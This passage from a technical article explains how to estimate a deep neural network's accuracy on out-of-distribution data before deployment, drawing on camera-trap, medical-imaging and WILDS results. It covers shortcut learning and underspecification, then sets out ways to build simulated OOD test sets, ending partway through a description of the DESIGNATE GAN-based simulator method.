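# Estimating the accuracy of deep neural networks on out-of-distribution data before deployment

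## What is being estimated, and at what point in a network's life?

A deep neural network (DNN) is a many-layered model that learns from examples to map inputs, such as images, to outputs, such as class labels. Engineers use DNNs to find tumours on tissue slides, read traffic signs for automated cars and identify animals in photographs from unattended cameras. Before deploying a network, developers measure how often it is right, usually on data from the same source as the training data. Once deployed, the network often receives data from elsewhere, such as another hospital, another country's roads or another forest, and its accuracy tends to fall. To learn about this fall in advance, developers have to measure accuracy on data that differ from the training data.

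Wildlife photos show how far accuracy can fall. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on images from camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement) at ten locations in the American Southwest. The classifier got 19.06% wrong on images from the same locations, taken on days left out of the training set, and 41.04% wrong on images from nine other locations in the same region, with much the same animals. Both figures correctly measure the network's error, and they differ because the test images come from different distributions.

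### Accuracy on a distribution

Write $f$ for a trained classifier, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. A distribution $P$ fixes which pairs $(x, y)$ turn up and how often. The accuracy of $f$ on $P$ is the probability that the classifier is right about a random pair from $P$:

$$A_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(x) = y]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has every image that $P$ could produce, so developers estimate it from a sample. They usually shuffle the labelled data and split it into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, and the validation set to choose between versions of the network and decide when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until the end, and the share of it that the network gets right is the estimate.

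This is a sound procedure, for a simple reason. If the test pairs are independent draws from the training distribution, and none of them influenced $f$, then the network gets each one right with probability $A_P(f)$. The average over $n$ of them centres on $A_P(f)$, with a typical error of $\sqrt{A_P(f)(1-A_P(f))/n}$. For an accuracy of 90% and 10,000 test images, that is 0.3 percentage points. (Camera traps strain the independence assumption, since they shoot in bursts and a careless shuffle puts near-identical frames on both sides of the split.)

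The argument covers $P$ and nothing else. Let $Q$ be the distribution that the network meets in use. Then

$$A_Q(f) = A_P(f) + [A_Q(f) - A_P(f)]$$

and the random split gives an estimate of the first term only. Ten times as many test images from $P$ would sharpen that estimate and leave the bracket as unknown as before. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same separation and adds that no theory can bound the extra term without some assumption about how the two distributions relate. Practitioners know the problem. *Democratising Camera Trap AI (2026)*, which presents a model for detecting UK mammals, reports strong scores on held-out images and then cautions that these images came from the same pool as the training set, so the scores do not establish how the model will do at a new site, with a new camera or in a new season.

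Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. A distribution can be divided into domains, which are groups of data that share a source or condition, such as one hospital, one camera or one kind of weather. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give each domain $d$ its own distribution $P_d$ and write the training distribution as a weighted mixture, $\sum_d q_d P_d$, and the test distribution as a mixture with different weights. For camera traps, each camera is a domain, and moving the classifier to new sites shifts all the weight from the old cameras to cameras that had zero weight in training.

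"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes where data come from, but people also apply it to single images, where its meaning is less clear. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, count an input as OOD if its probability under the training distribution is close to zero. Many images from a new camera would not count as OOD by this definition. For example, a close-up of a coyote against a black night background could have come from any camera.

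### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ differs between training and deployment. The joint distribution factorises as $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)P(x \mid y)$, and the standard names for shifts indicate which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule from input to label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but each class looks the same as before. For example, coyotes might make up a tenth of the pictures at one camera and half at the next. Under concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. If zoologists split one species into two, the correct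 label for the same photograph changes.

Papers differ in how they use these terms. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a class that did not exist in training at all. This is an extreme case, since a classifier with no output for a species will get every picture of it wrong. Real changes of setting also mix the categories. Koh and colleagues list differences between camera traps in illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequency of animals, so a new site brings at least covariate and label shift together. The two also interact, because $P(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)P(y)$ by Bayes' rule. When coyotes become more common, the best guess about a blurred shape at dusk changes too, even though coyotes look the same.

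New data may simply be harder, so a low score on it also doesn't prove that distribution shift is the cause. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat fields, which are denser in some regions. The wheat heads there would be hard to pick out even for a network trained only on those fields. A developer who only wants to know the accuracy in use can ignore this distinction, but it matters for fixing the problem, since more varied training data may do little for images that are hard anyway.

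### The training data and the operational design domain

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which it should work. Hodge and colleagues map how the ODD and the training distribution differ, using a traffic-sign reader as the example.

Some inputs lie outside the ODD, such as a Chinese sign in front of a car built for the European market. Others lie inside the ODD but are poorly covered by the training data, such as a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images. The model can also have gaps in what it learned, for example when developers pick the training settings that give the best overall score and the resulting network has never learned one particular sign.

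These cases call for different tests. The developers make no claims about the system outside the ODD, and measuring accuracy there is useful mainly because people do use systems outside their ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for US roads that someone imports to the UK. An OOD test set matters most for the poorly covered parts of the ODD, since the system is supposed to work there and a random split will contain almost no examples from them. Hodge and colleagues count the learning gaps as OOD relative to the model. Under the definition above, they are failures on ID data, and an ordinary test set can expose them if it has enough examples of the sign and someone checks the scores for each sign separately.

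An ODD also doesn't specify how often things occur. "Any fixed camera in the American Southwest, by day or night" doesn't determine how many pictures will show bobcats or how many will be taken after dark. Many distributions therefore fit inside one ODD, and a network's accuracy can differ between them.

### Four quantities with one name

Writers use "OOD accuracy" for at least four different numbers. Suppose developers plan to deploy a wildlife classifier on three new cameras and first label 10,000 images from them. The figures below are made up to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

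| Camera | Test images | Correct | Accuracy | Images in first year of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterhole | 8,000 | 6,400 | 80% | 3,000 |
| Forest path | 1,500 | 900 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Ridge | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1,000 |

**Accuracy on one named dataset** is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right, here 7,450 out of 10,000, or 74.5%. The busy waterhole has the most influence on it. Most papers report this number. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) measured a species accuracy of 0.901 for a regional African model on 31,131 images from sites in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that had not contributed to its training. SpeciesNet, a global classifier, reached 0.530 on the same images.

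An accuracy figure has to be reported with the name of the dataset it was measured on. Koh and colleagues trained a network on images from 243 camera traps and measured an average accuracy of 75.7% on new images from those cameras, 71.6% on a set of 48 new cameras and 62.7% on another set of 32 new cameras. The cameras were assigned to the sets at random, yet accuracy differed by 8.9 percentage points between the two sets of new cameras and by only 4.1 points between the original cameras and the set of 48. One reason is that the set of 32 had a smaller proportion of empty frames. Results on the Caltech camera-trap collection also vary. The error that Beery and colleagues found at new locations corresponds to 59% accuracy, while Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues got 31% with a different network and a different split over many more locations.

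**The average over domains** weights each camera equally, which gives (80 + 60 + 30) / 3, or 56.7%. It can differ greatly from the pooled accuracy when domains vary in size, and in the camera-trap data of Koh and colleagues, the number of images per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. The pooled accuracy is the right measure for sorting a large archive from the same cameras in the same proportions. Someone about to install the classifier at one more site needs the average over cameras instead, because it estimates the accuracy at a camera picked at random, provided the new camera resembles those in the test.

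**Accuracy on the worst domain** is 30%, at the ridge. It matters when a good average doesn't help the people at the worst site. Koh and colleagues report that a network classifying land use from satellite images is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa, and they score it by its worst region. The minimum can be noisy, because a camera with a single test image scores either 0% or 100%. For a dataset of product reviews with thousands of reviewers as domains, they report accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers instead.

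In practice, an average conceals wide variation. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a large biological vision model, at 546 camera traps without any training on those sites. It scored above 90% at 161 sites and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

**Accuracy over a period of deployment** is the share of right answers among all inputs that arrive between two dates. In the made-up example, the forest path camera is the busy one in the first year, so accuracy over that year is (2,400 + 3,600 + 300) / 10,000, or 63%. This calculation assumes that accuracy at each camera stays as the developers measured it, but in reality that changes too. At their known locations, Beery and colleagues put odd days in the test set and even days in the training set, because splitting the data at a single date had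 added difficulty from changes in vegetation and animal populations.

Jeon and colleagues studied this directly by dividing each camera's images into intervals of about 30 days and scoring the model on each interval. At 20 of the cameras, BioCLIP 2 averaged 75.8% without fine-tuning, but 53.2% on the following interval after plain fine-tuning on all the labelled images from the same camera so far. They attribute the loss partly to change between intervals and partly to how few pictures of most species a camera collects in a month. Their scores weight every species equally, so they are not quite the share of correct answers a ranger would see.

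Weighting species equally can greatly change the measured drop in performance. For the network of Koh and colleagues, average accuracy fell by only 4 points between the known cameras and the 48 new ones. Macro F1, which combines missed animals and wrong identifications into a score for each species and then averages over species, fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Average accuracy mostly reflects pictures of common animals or of nothing, because most of the pictures are of these.

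### Being right and noticing that data are new

Out-of-domain generalisation is a network's ability to stay accurate on domains absent from its training. OOD detection is a different task, in which a program called a detector flags inputs as out of distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection (2025)* describes this task as a hypothesis test on a single input $x$. The null hypothesis is that $x$ comes from the training distribution, and the detector rejects it if a score computed from $x$ falls below a threshold. The test doesn't use the correct label $y$, so even a perfect detector doesn't show whether the network classified $x$ correctly.

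A system can be good at generalising to new data or at detecting it without being good at both. On the Caltech camera traps, the classifier of Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues dropped from 91% accuracy at known cameras to 31% at new ones, while their best detector told the two groups apart with a balanced accuracy (the mean of its success rates on familiar and on new images) of 0.89. A system could also do both well, with a classifier that names every animal at a new site correctly and a detector that correctly flags every image as new.

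A detector's score can separate familiar from unfamiliar images without tracking the network's accuracy on each one. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) examines the link between score and accuracy in a network trained to label the parts of synthetic street scenes at dawn. A second branch learned to reconstruct the input image, on the theory that unfamiliar scenes would reconstruct badly. Averaged over 50 frames, the reconstruction score perfectly separated dawn from night, fog, rain and the other conditions, and the network was far less accurate outside dawn. But the score alone did not give the network's accuracy on an image, and among the unfamiliar images, better reconstruction went with slightly lower accuracy.

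### Design time and runtime

Design time is the period before deployment, when developers build and test the network. Runtime is the period after deployment, when the network handles real inputs, usually without known labels.

At design time, the developers have the network, the training data and the written ODD. They can compute accuracy on any dataset they can label, including one chosen, altered or generated to represent conditions absent from training. They can also compute the average and worst accuracy across the domains they have data for, and measure how often a detector flags the new data in those datasets.

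Accuracy over a period of deployment depends on facts that don't exist yet: which sites the users choose, what the seasons do there, and the shift incidence, meaning the share of runtime inputs that are out of distribution (OOD). At runtime, inputs are plentiful but unlabelled unless a field team identifies the animals in a sample by hand. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues conclude that evaluation has to continue for as long as the network is in use, because any fixed test set reflects a single shift incidence and an unchanging environment. Their own runtime method still requires accuracies measured beforehand on labelled in-distribution (ID) and OOD data. The decision to deploy also can't wait for runtime evidence. In the process Hodge and colleagues describe, the safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, needs approval before the system goes into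 service.

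## What does an in-distribution test set fail to show?

A test score counts right answers without recording how the network reached them. Suppose two classifiers $f$ and $g$ give the same answer on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs from the training distribution $P$. Their accuracies on $P$ then differ by at most that share:

$$|A_P(f) - A_P(g)| \le \Pr_{x\sim P}[f(x) \ne g(x)] = \varepsilon$$

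A network's accuracy on an in-distribution (ID) test set implies nothing about its accuracy on $Q$, the distribution of inputs it receives in use. If $f$ and $g$ disagree on most inputs from $Q$, one can be right nearly every time and the other nearly always wrong. A developer with only an ID test set can't tell which of the two they have trained.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ID test data but fails on OOD data. In their toy example, a small network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on any of at least three features would work on these images and on test images with the same layout: shape, the number of white pixels (the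 moons are smaller), or position. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape.

Varying the position exposed this rule, but exposing pixel counting would have required shapes of random sizes. An OOD test set therefore reveals only the shortcuts that fail on it.

Networks that classify photographs often use the background as a shortcut. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass but fail on a cow on a beach. Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because cows usually stand on grass in large datasets too.

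According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so knowing the hospital was useful for predicting it.

A made-up example shows how useful identifying the hospital can be. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 scans, with pneumonia in 300 from the first and 20 from the second. A program that only identifies the hospital gives every scan from the first the same score, and every scan from the second the same lower score. The AUC, a common measure for such scores, is the probability that a random scan with the disease scores higher than a random scan without it, counting ties as half. This program's AUC is 0.76 on the pooled scans but 0.5, the same as random guessing,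 within either hospital.

The study behind this case, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), compared scores at old and new hospitals and also tested training sets in which the hospital systems' pneumonia rates differed by varying amounts. The larger the difference, the more the networks exploited it and the worse they did on outside data. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the researchers varied the shortcut itself. They also warn that training and testing at a single hospital may not solve the problem, because one scanner may serve intensive care and another outpatients.

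A later study, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), tried to remove a shortcut by training a classifier to ignore the direction from which the X-ray was taken. This classifier did better at outside hospitals than a standard one.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, so shortcuts in the data don't fully explain the failures. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out ID data.

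In their example of an unavoidable shortcut, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, so the most accurate classifier on those images has to use the ink. Under underspecification, by contrast, a network that relies on the right features would have scored just as well, but the ID data give no reason to prefer it, and arbitrary details of training determine which network is produced.

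D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. Let $I$ be the number of infected people, $\beta$ the rate of transmission and $D$ the average number of days for which someone is infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the model reduces to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. The pairs $\beta = 0.5, D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.35, D = 20$ both give growth of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the full model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 23% for the first pair and 58% for the second.

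D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in deep networks by varying the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, 30 times on ImageNet. All 30 runs started from the same pretrained weights, but the seed and the method of setting the initial values for fine-tuning varied.

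They then ran every copy on the ordinary ImageNet test images and on several stress tests. Some stress tests used the same images with severe pixelation, low contrast, motion blur or changed brightness. Another, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of objects in varied settings and positions, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. The table gives the mean accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in brackets, both in percentage points.

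| Test set | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On ordinary ImageNet, ResNet-50 copies two standard deviations below and above the mean have accuracies of 75.7% and 76.1%, a difference too small for any developer to care about. On pixelated images, the corresponding accuracies are roughly 15% and 25%.

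Choosing the copy with the highest ordinary accuracy would not have helped much. For the altered images, the correlations between ordinary accuracy and stress-test accuracy were weak, and all their 95% confidence intervals included zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.22, and its interval also included zero. For BiT it was 0.47, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71, so ordinary accuracy was somewhat informative in that case.

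To check whether the copies really differed or some had just been lucky, D'Amour and colleagues also compared the spread in the copies' accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell on them at random. On ordinary ImageNet, the spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.203 for ResNet-50 and 0.474 for BiT). On ObjectNet, it was much larger than chance would explain (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and p < 0.001 for BiT). The copies therefore differed systematically in ways that could not be detected on the ordinary test set.

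However, the choice of seed accounts for little of the overall fall in accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points on average, while the standard deviation between copies was only 2.4 points, so even the best seed would have produced a network that could not reliably classify pixelated images. But changing the seed explores only a few of the networks that would score equally well on ID data, so the experiment may understate how much they can differ.

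The same researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random initialisation. The AUC varied more between copies on a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test set (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from the new camera. Two copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual disease rates) on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

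Not every dataset shows this extra spread. Koh and colleagues found that, in the WILDS benchmark, the standard deviation between training runs averaged 2.6 points on OOD data and 2.0 on ID data, excluding two datasets scored on small subgroups. They suggest that training on many domains and using OOD validation data to choose between versions of the network may have limited the spread; the ImageNet copies had neither advantage.

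Finding such failures takes extra data, which developers often lack. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, review a range of reported failures and observe that most were found only through stress tests or OOD data. They add that industry seldom does such testing, partly because of its cost.

### New images for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The stress tests above change the images on purpose, but these researchers repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired crowd workers to check the labels, giving them near-identical instructions to the original ones. For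 CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the original source, and two of the researchers labelled them.

Every network tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error could explain about one point of the drop. The newer networks lost no more accuracy than the older ones, which suggests that the drop was not caused by researchers tuning networks against the old test sets for years.

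Recht and colleagues instead suspected the selection of images. For each candidate photograph, they had recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the given class. Their main test set, designed to match ImageNet on this measure, had an average agreement of 0.73, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original for a second set, with an average agreement of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher for a third, with 0.93. All three sets contained correctly labelled images from the same pool, so the choice of images alone moved accuracy by about 14 points.

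Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. About ten workers had judged each image, so its agreement score was noisy. The original ImageNet images had already been filtered for clarity, while the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many ambiguous ones. A new image that scored 0.8 was therefore more likely than an original image with the same score to be an ambiguous photograph that had scored too high by chance.

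In a simple version of their model, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of clarity in the unfiltered pool of images. Matching with $n$ workers per image then gives a test set in which a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, 29% of the new test set would be no clearer than the unfiltered pool.

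When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained by it, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from images that were accidentally harder. But images that are harder for networks are not necessarily harder for people. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found no significant drop in human accuracy on the new images that were hardest for the networks.

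### Gaps between real domains

Larger changes in the data source can produce larger performance gaps. Koh and colleagues report a drop in performance on all ten WILDS datasets, seven of which appear below. The figures are percentages, averaged over several training runs.

| Task | Change at test time | Source of the ID figure | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours on tissue slides | New hospital | Training hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 |
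| Gene changes in cell images | New experimental batches | Same batches, partly included in training | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Wheat heads in photographs | New places and times | Same places, partly included in training | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | Same years, partly included in training | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Next word of program code | New code repositories | Training repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |
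| Star ratings from reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile | Average over reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | Average over all comments | 92.2 | 56.0 |

These numbers don't show how far accuracy falls in a typical deployment, because Koh and colleagues chose the datasets for their large drops. The gaps also differ somewhat in what they measure. For cells, wheat and land use, the ID figure comes from a second network trained partly on data from the new domains. Both networks are tested on the same distribution, so differences in image difficulty don't contribute to the gap. The tumour figures compare slides from different hospitals, so some of the 22.9 points could be due to harder slides.

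To separate the two effects, write $f_P$ for a network trained on the old distribution and $f_Q$ for one trained on the new. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$A_P(f_P) - A_Q(f_P) = [A_P(f_P) - A_Q(f_Q)] + [A_Q(f_Q) - A_Q(f_P)]$$

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the loss from training on the wrong data. Koh and colleagues provide the numbers for a network that predicts where a protein called MAX binds to DNA. They score it by average precision, which replaces accuracy in the formula. It scored 68.3 on the cell types it trained on and 45.0 on liver, a gap of 23.3. But a network trained on liver data reached only 57.6 on liver. So 10.7 points of the gap reflect difficulty and 12.6 the shift. The liver data came from a human donor and were noisier than the data from laboratory cell lines. (The liver network also had fewer cell types to learn from, which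 may have lowered its score and exaggerated the first part.)

Some shifts hardly affect performance. Koh and colleagues trained a network to recognise which of nine kinds of object, such as cars and traffic signs, appear in a driving image. Its score fell by only one point, from 87.9% to 86.9%, when it was moved from New York to California. It scored 89.7% on images taken outside daylight hours, higher than its 87.1% on a mixture of day and night, though about half its training images were also taken outside daylight hours. Other researchers had found that networks do worse at night when they have to locate or outline the objects. Recognising that a dark image contains a car may be easier because the tail lights are visible.

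Time made little difference to performance on product reviews either. In each year from 2014 to 2018, a network trained on reviews from 2000 to 2013 did at most 1.1 points worse than a network trained on reviews from those later years.

All these networks date from 2020 or earlier, and the gaps for newer networks may differ in size. Pretraining on more data seems to help: BiT's accuracy on ObjectNet was twice ResNet-50's. But the performance of large pretrained models is still uneven, as Jeon and colleagues' 2026 tests of BioCLIP 2 at camera traps showed. Those tests had no ID baseline, so they don't measure a drop in accuracy.

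### Weak subgroups within the training distribution

The toxic-comment dataset differs from most of the others in the table because every demographic group in its test set also appears in training. Measuring accuracy for each group on data from the original source would have revealed the network's 56.0% on the worst group, which the average of 92.2% concealed. O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) call this problem "hidden stratification" in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*.

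If a model is less accurate on a group that makes up a share $w$ of the test set, the group lowers the average accuracy by $w$ times the difference between the model's accuracy on the rest and on the group. For a group that makes up 2% of the data, with 56% accuracy compared with 93% on the rest, the average drops by about 0.7 points.

Developers can score each group separately if they have recorded who belongs to it, but small groups give noisy estimates. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a skin-disease classifier on about 4,000 images, of which only 109 showed skin type V, one of the darker types on a standard six-step scale. If accuracy in that group were 70%, the estimate would have a standard error of 4.4 points. For type IV, with 798 images, the copies varied more than expected by chance (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence, because the researchers ran the same test on four skin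 types.

A low score for a subgroup doesn't always mean that the training data contained too little of it. Koh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on records of police stops in New York to predict who was carrying a weapon. With the threshold set to find 60% of the weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged had one, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians. When they trained it on the same number of stops, all of Black pedestrians, the figure for Black pedestrians was 13.1%. Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops, so a shortage of data was not the problem. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

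Scoring subgroups on ID data can also miss differences between them that appear only on later data. The land-use network's gap between Africa and the Americas appeared only when Koh and colleagues tested the network on satellite images from later years.

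## How is an out-of-distribution test set made before deployment?

To find failures that a random split misses, developers need labelled data from conditions that are not in the training set. A simulated OOD set is a labelled dataset that they choose, alter or generate before deployment to represent those conditions. They can make such a set in five ways.

| Method | What it needs | Source of the labels | What can change |
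|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a domain | Data sorted by source, and a new training run | Existing labels | Anything that differs between the recorded domains |
| Reweight or resample | A record of each image's class or condition | Existing labels | The mix of classes and conditions |
| Corrupt images | A program that adds noise, blur or fog | Existing labels, if they still apply | Image quality, some weather |
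| Render scenes | A simulator with suitable scenery | The simulator | Layout, viewpoint, rare events |
| Generate or alter images | A trained generative model | The image or map it starts from, or people | Appearance, plus layout if a simulator supplies it |

### Withholding a domain

Developers sort their data by source, withhold everything from one source, train the network on the rest and score it on the withheld data. Beery et al. and Koh et al. tested their camera-trap classifiers on images from withheld cameras. These images are real and already labeled, and they differ from the training images in every way that the sites differ, including ways that nobody thought of.

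The method requires a training run without the withheld domain, so a company that buys a trained network can't use the method unless it has data the network never saw. Developers who train their own network often put the withheld data back for the final training run, so the network they deploy isn't quite the one they tested. The test also covers only the kinds of differences found among the domains they have. A classifier that does well on images from a withheld camera in Arizona may still fail on images from a Norwegian forest.

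The withheld data should not influence the network in any way, including through the choice of training settings. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 tests in which they withheld, for example, every material containing a particular element. Tuning the settings for each test would have taken too much computation, so they tuned them once on a random sample of the whole database, which included materials they later withheld. The leak is probably small, but a developer who reports accuracy at an "unseen" hospital should choose the settings without that hospital's data.

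Developers can also withhold each domain in turn, which gives them several scores to combine.

### Reweighting and resampling

Sometimes developers have images of every condition but expect a different mix in use. They can then keep the test images and change how much each one counts. Let $a_g$ be the accuracy on group $g$, such as night images, and let $q_g$ be that group's expected share in use. The estimate is

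$$\hat{A}_Q = \sum_g q_g\, a_g$$

Suppose a test set has 9,500 daytime images, of which the network gets 90% right, and 500 night images, of which it gets 60% right. Its accuracy on the whole set is 88.5%. If half the images in deployment will be taken at night, its estimated accuracy there is 75%.

Each night image now counts 19 times as much as a daytime image, so the result depends heavily on a few hundred images. If $w_i$ is the weight of image $i$ and the weights add up to 1, the effective sample size is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is 1,900 here. The weighted estimate is roughly as precise as a plain average over 1,900 images. Resampling instead draws a new test set with the right mix, for example all 500 night images and 500 random daytime ones. This is simpler, but it discards 9,000 daytime images.

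The choice of images can matter a great deal, as the 14-point spread across the three ImageNet test sets of Recht and colleagues showed.

Reweighting can represent label shift, where the groups are classes, and changes in the mix of recorded conditions. It assumes that the images within each group will look the same in use as in the test set. It can't represent a condition with no images, because there is no measured accuracy to weight.

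### Corrupting images

Developers can also use a program to damage their ordinary test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the standard set of this kind, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It contains 75 altered versions of the ImageNet test set, one for each of 15 kinds of corruption at each of five severities. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and frost, and digital effects such as pixelation.

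The error score compares a network with AlexNet, an old classifier, because some corruptions are harder than others. Let $E_{s,c}(f)$ be the error of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines the corruption error as

$$CE_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

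The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's error on clean images before taking the ratio, so it measures how much accuracy is lost to corruption.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose a network gets 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% wrong at the five severities of fog, while AlexNet gets 60, 65, 75, 85 and 90% wrong. The sums are 300 and 375, so the corruption error is 80%. If the network gets 24% of clean images wrong and AlexNet 44%, fog adds 180 points to the network's total and 155 to AlexNet's, and the relative corruption error is 116%. The network is better than AlexNet at every severity of fog, but it loses more accuracy to fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks, where robustness by the relative score declined from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNet.

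A developer who wants to estimate accuracy should use the plain average error, because an mCE of 80% doesn't mean the network gets 80% of images wrong. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both measures and cautions that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. Both measures count every corruption and severity equally, which is unlikely to match how often each occurs in real photos.

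Corrupting existing images takes little work because they are already labeled, but it covers only some kinds of covariate shift. Adding fog to a photograph of a cow on grass doesn't remove the grass, so testing on the foggy image can't reveal that the network relies on the grass to recognize the cow.

### Simulators and generative models

A simulator computes the image that a camera would record in a virtual world. AirSim, an open-source simulator for cars and drones, also outputs a map with the correct class of every pixel, such as road, car or building. Developers therefore don't have to label the images by hand, and they can stage events too rare or dangerous to photograph.

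Rendered images look different from photographs, so a network may fail on them for reasons that would never arise on a real street. For example, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, point out that AirSim's streets resemble American residential areas and look very different from European towns. Their method, DESIGNATE, tries to fix this mismatch with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. A generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator to make them realistic.

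Attaoui and colleagues tested DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. It had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs from European cities. DESIGNATE works as follows:

1. A search program picks a position and direction for the car, and AirSim produces the map of correct pixel classes for that view.
2. The GAN turns the map into a realistic street image. It learned to do this from the Cityscapes photographs and their maps.
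3. DeepLabV3 labels the image, and the program computes the intersection over union (IoU) for cars. This is the number of pixels that belong to a car in both the map and the network's answer, divided by the number that belong to a car in either.
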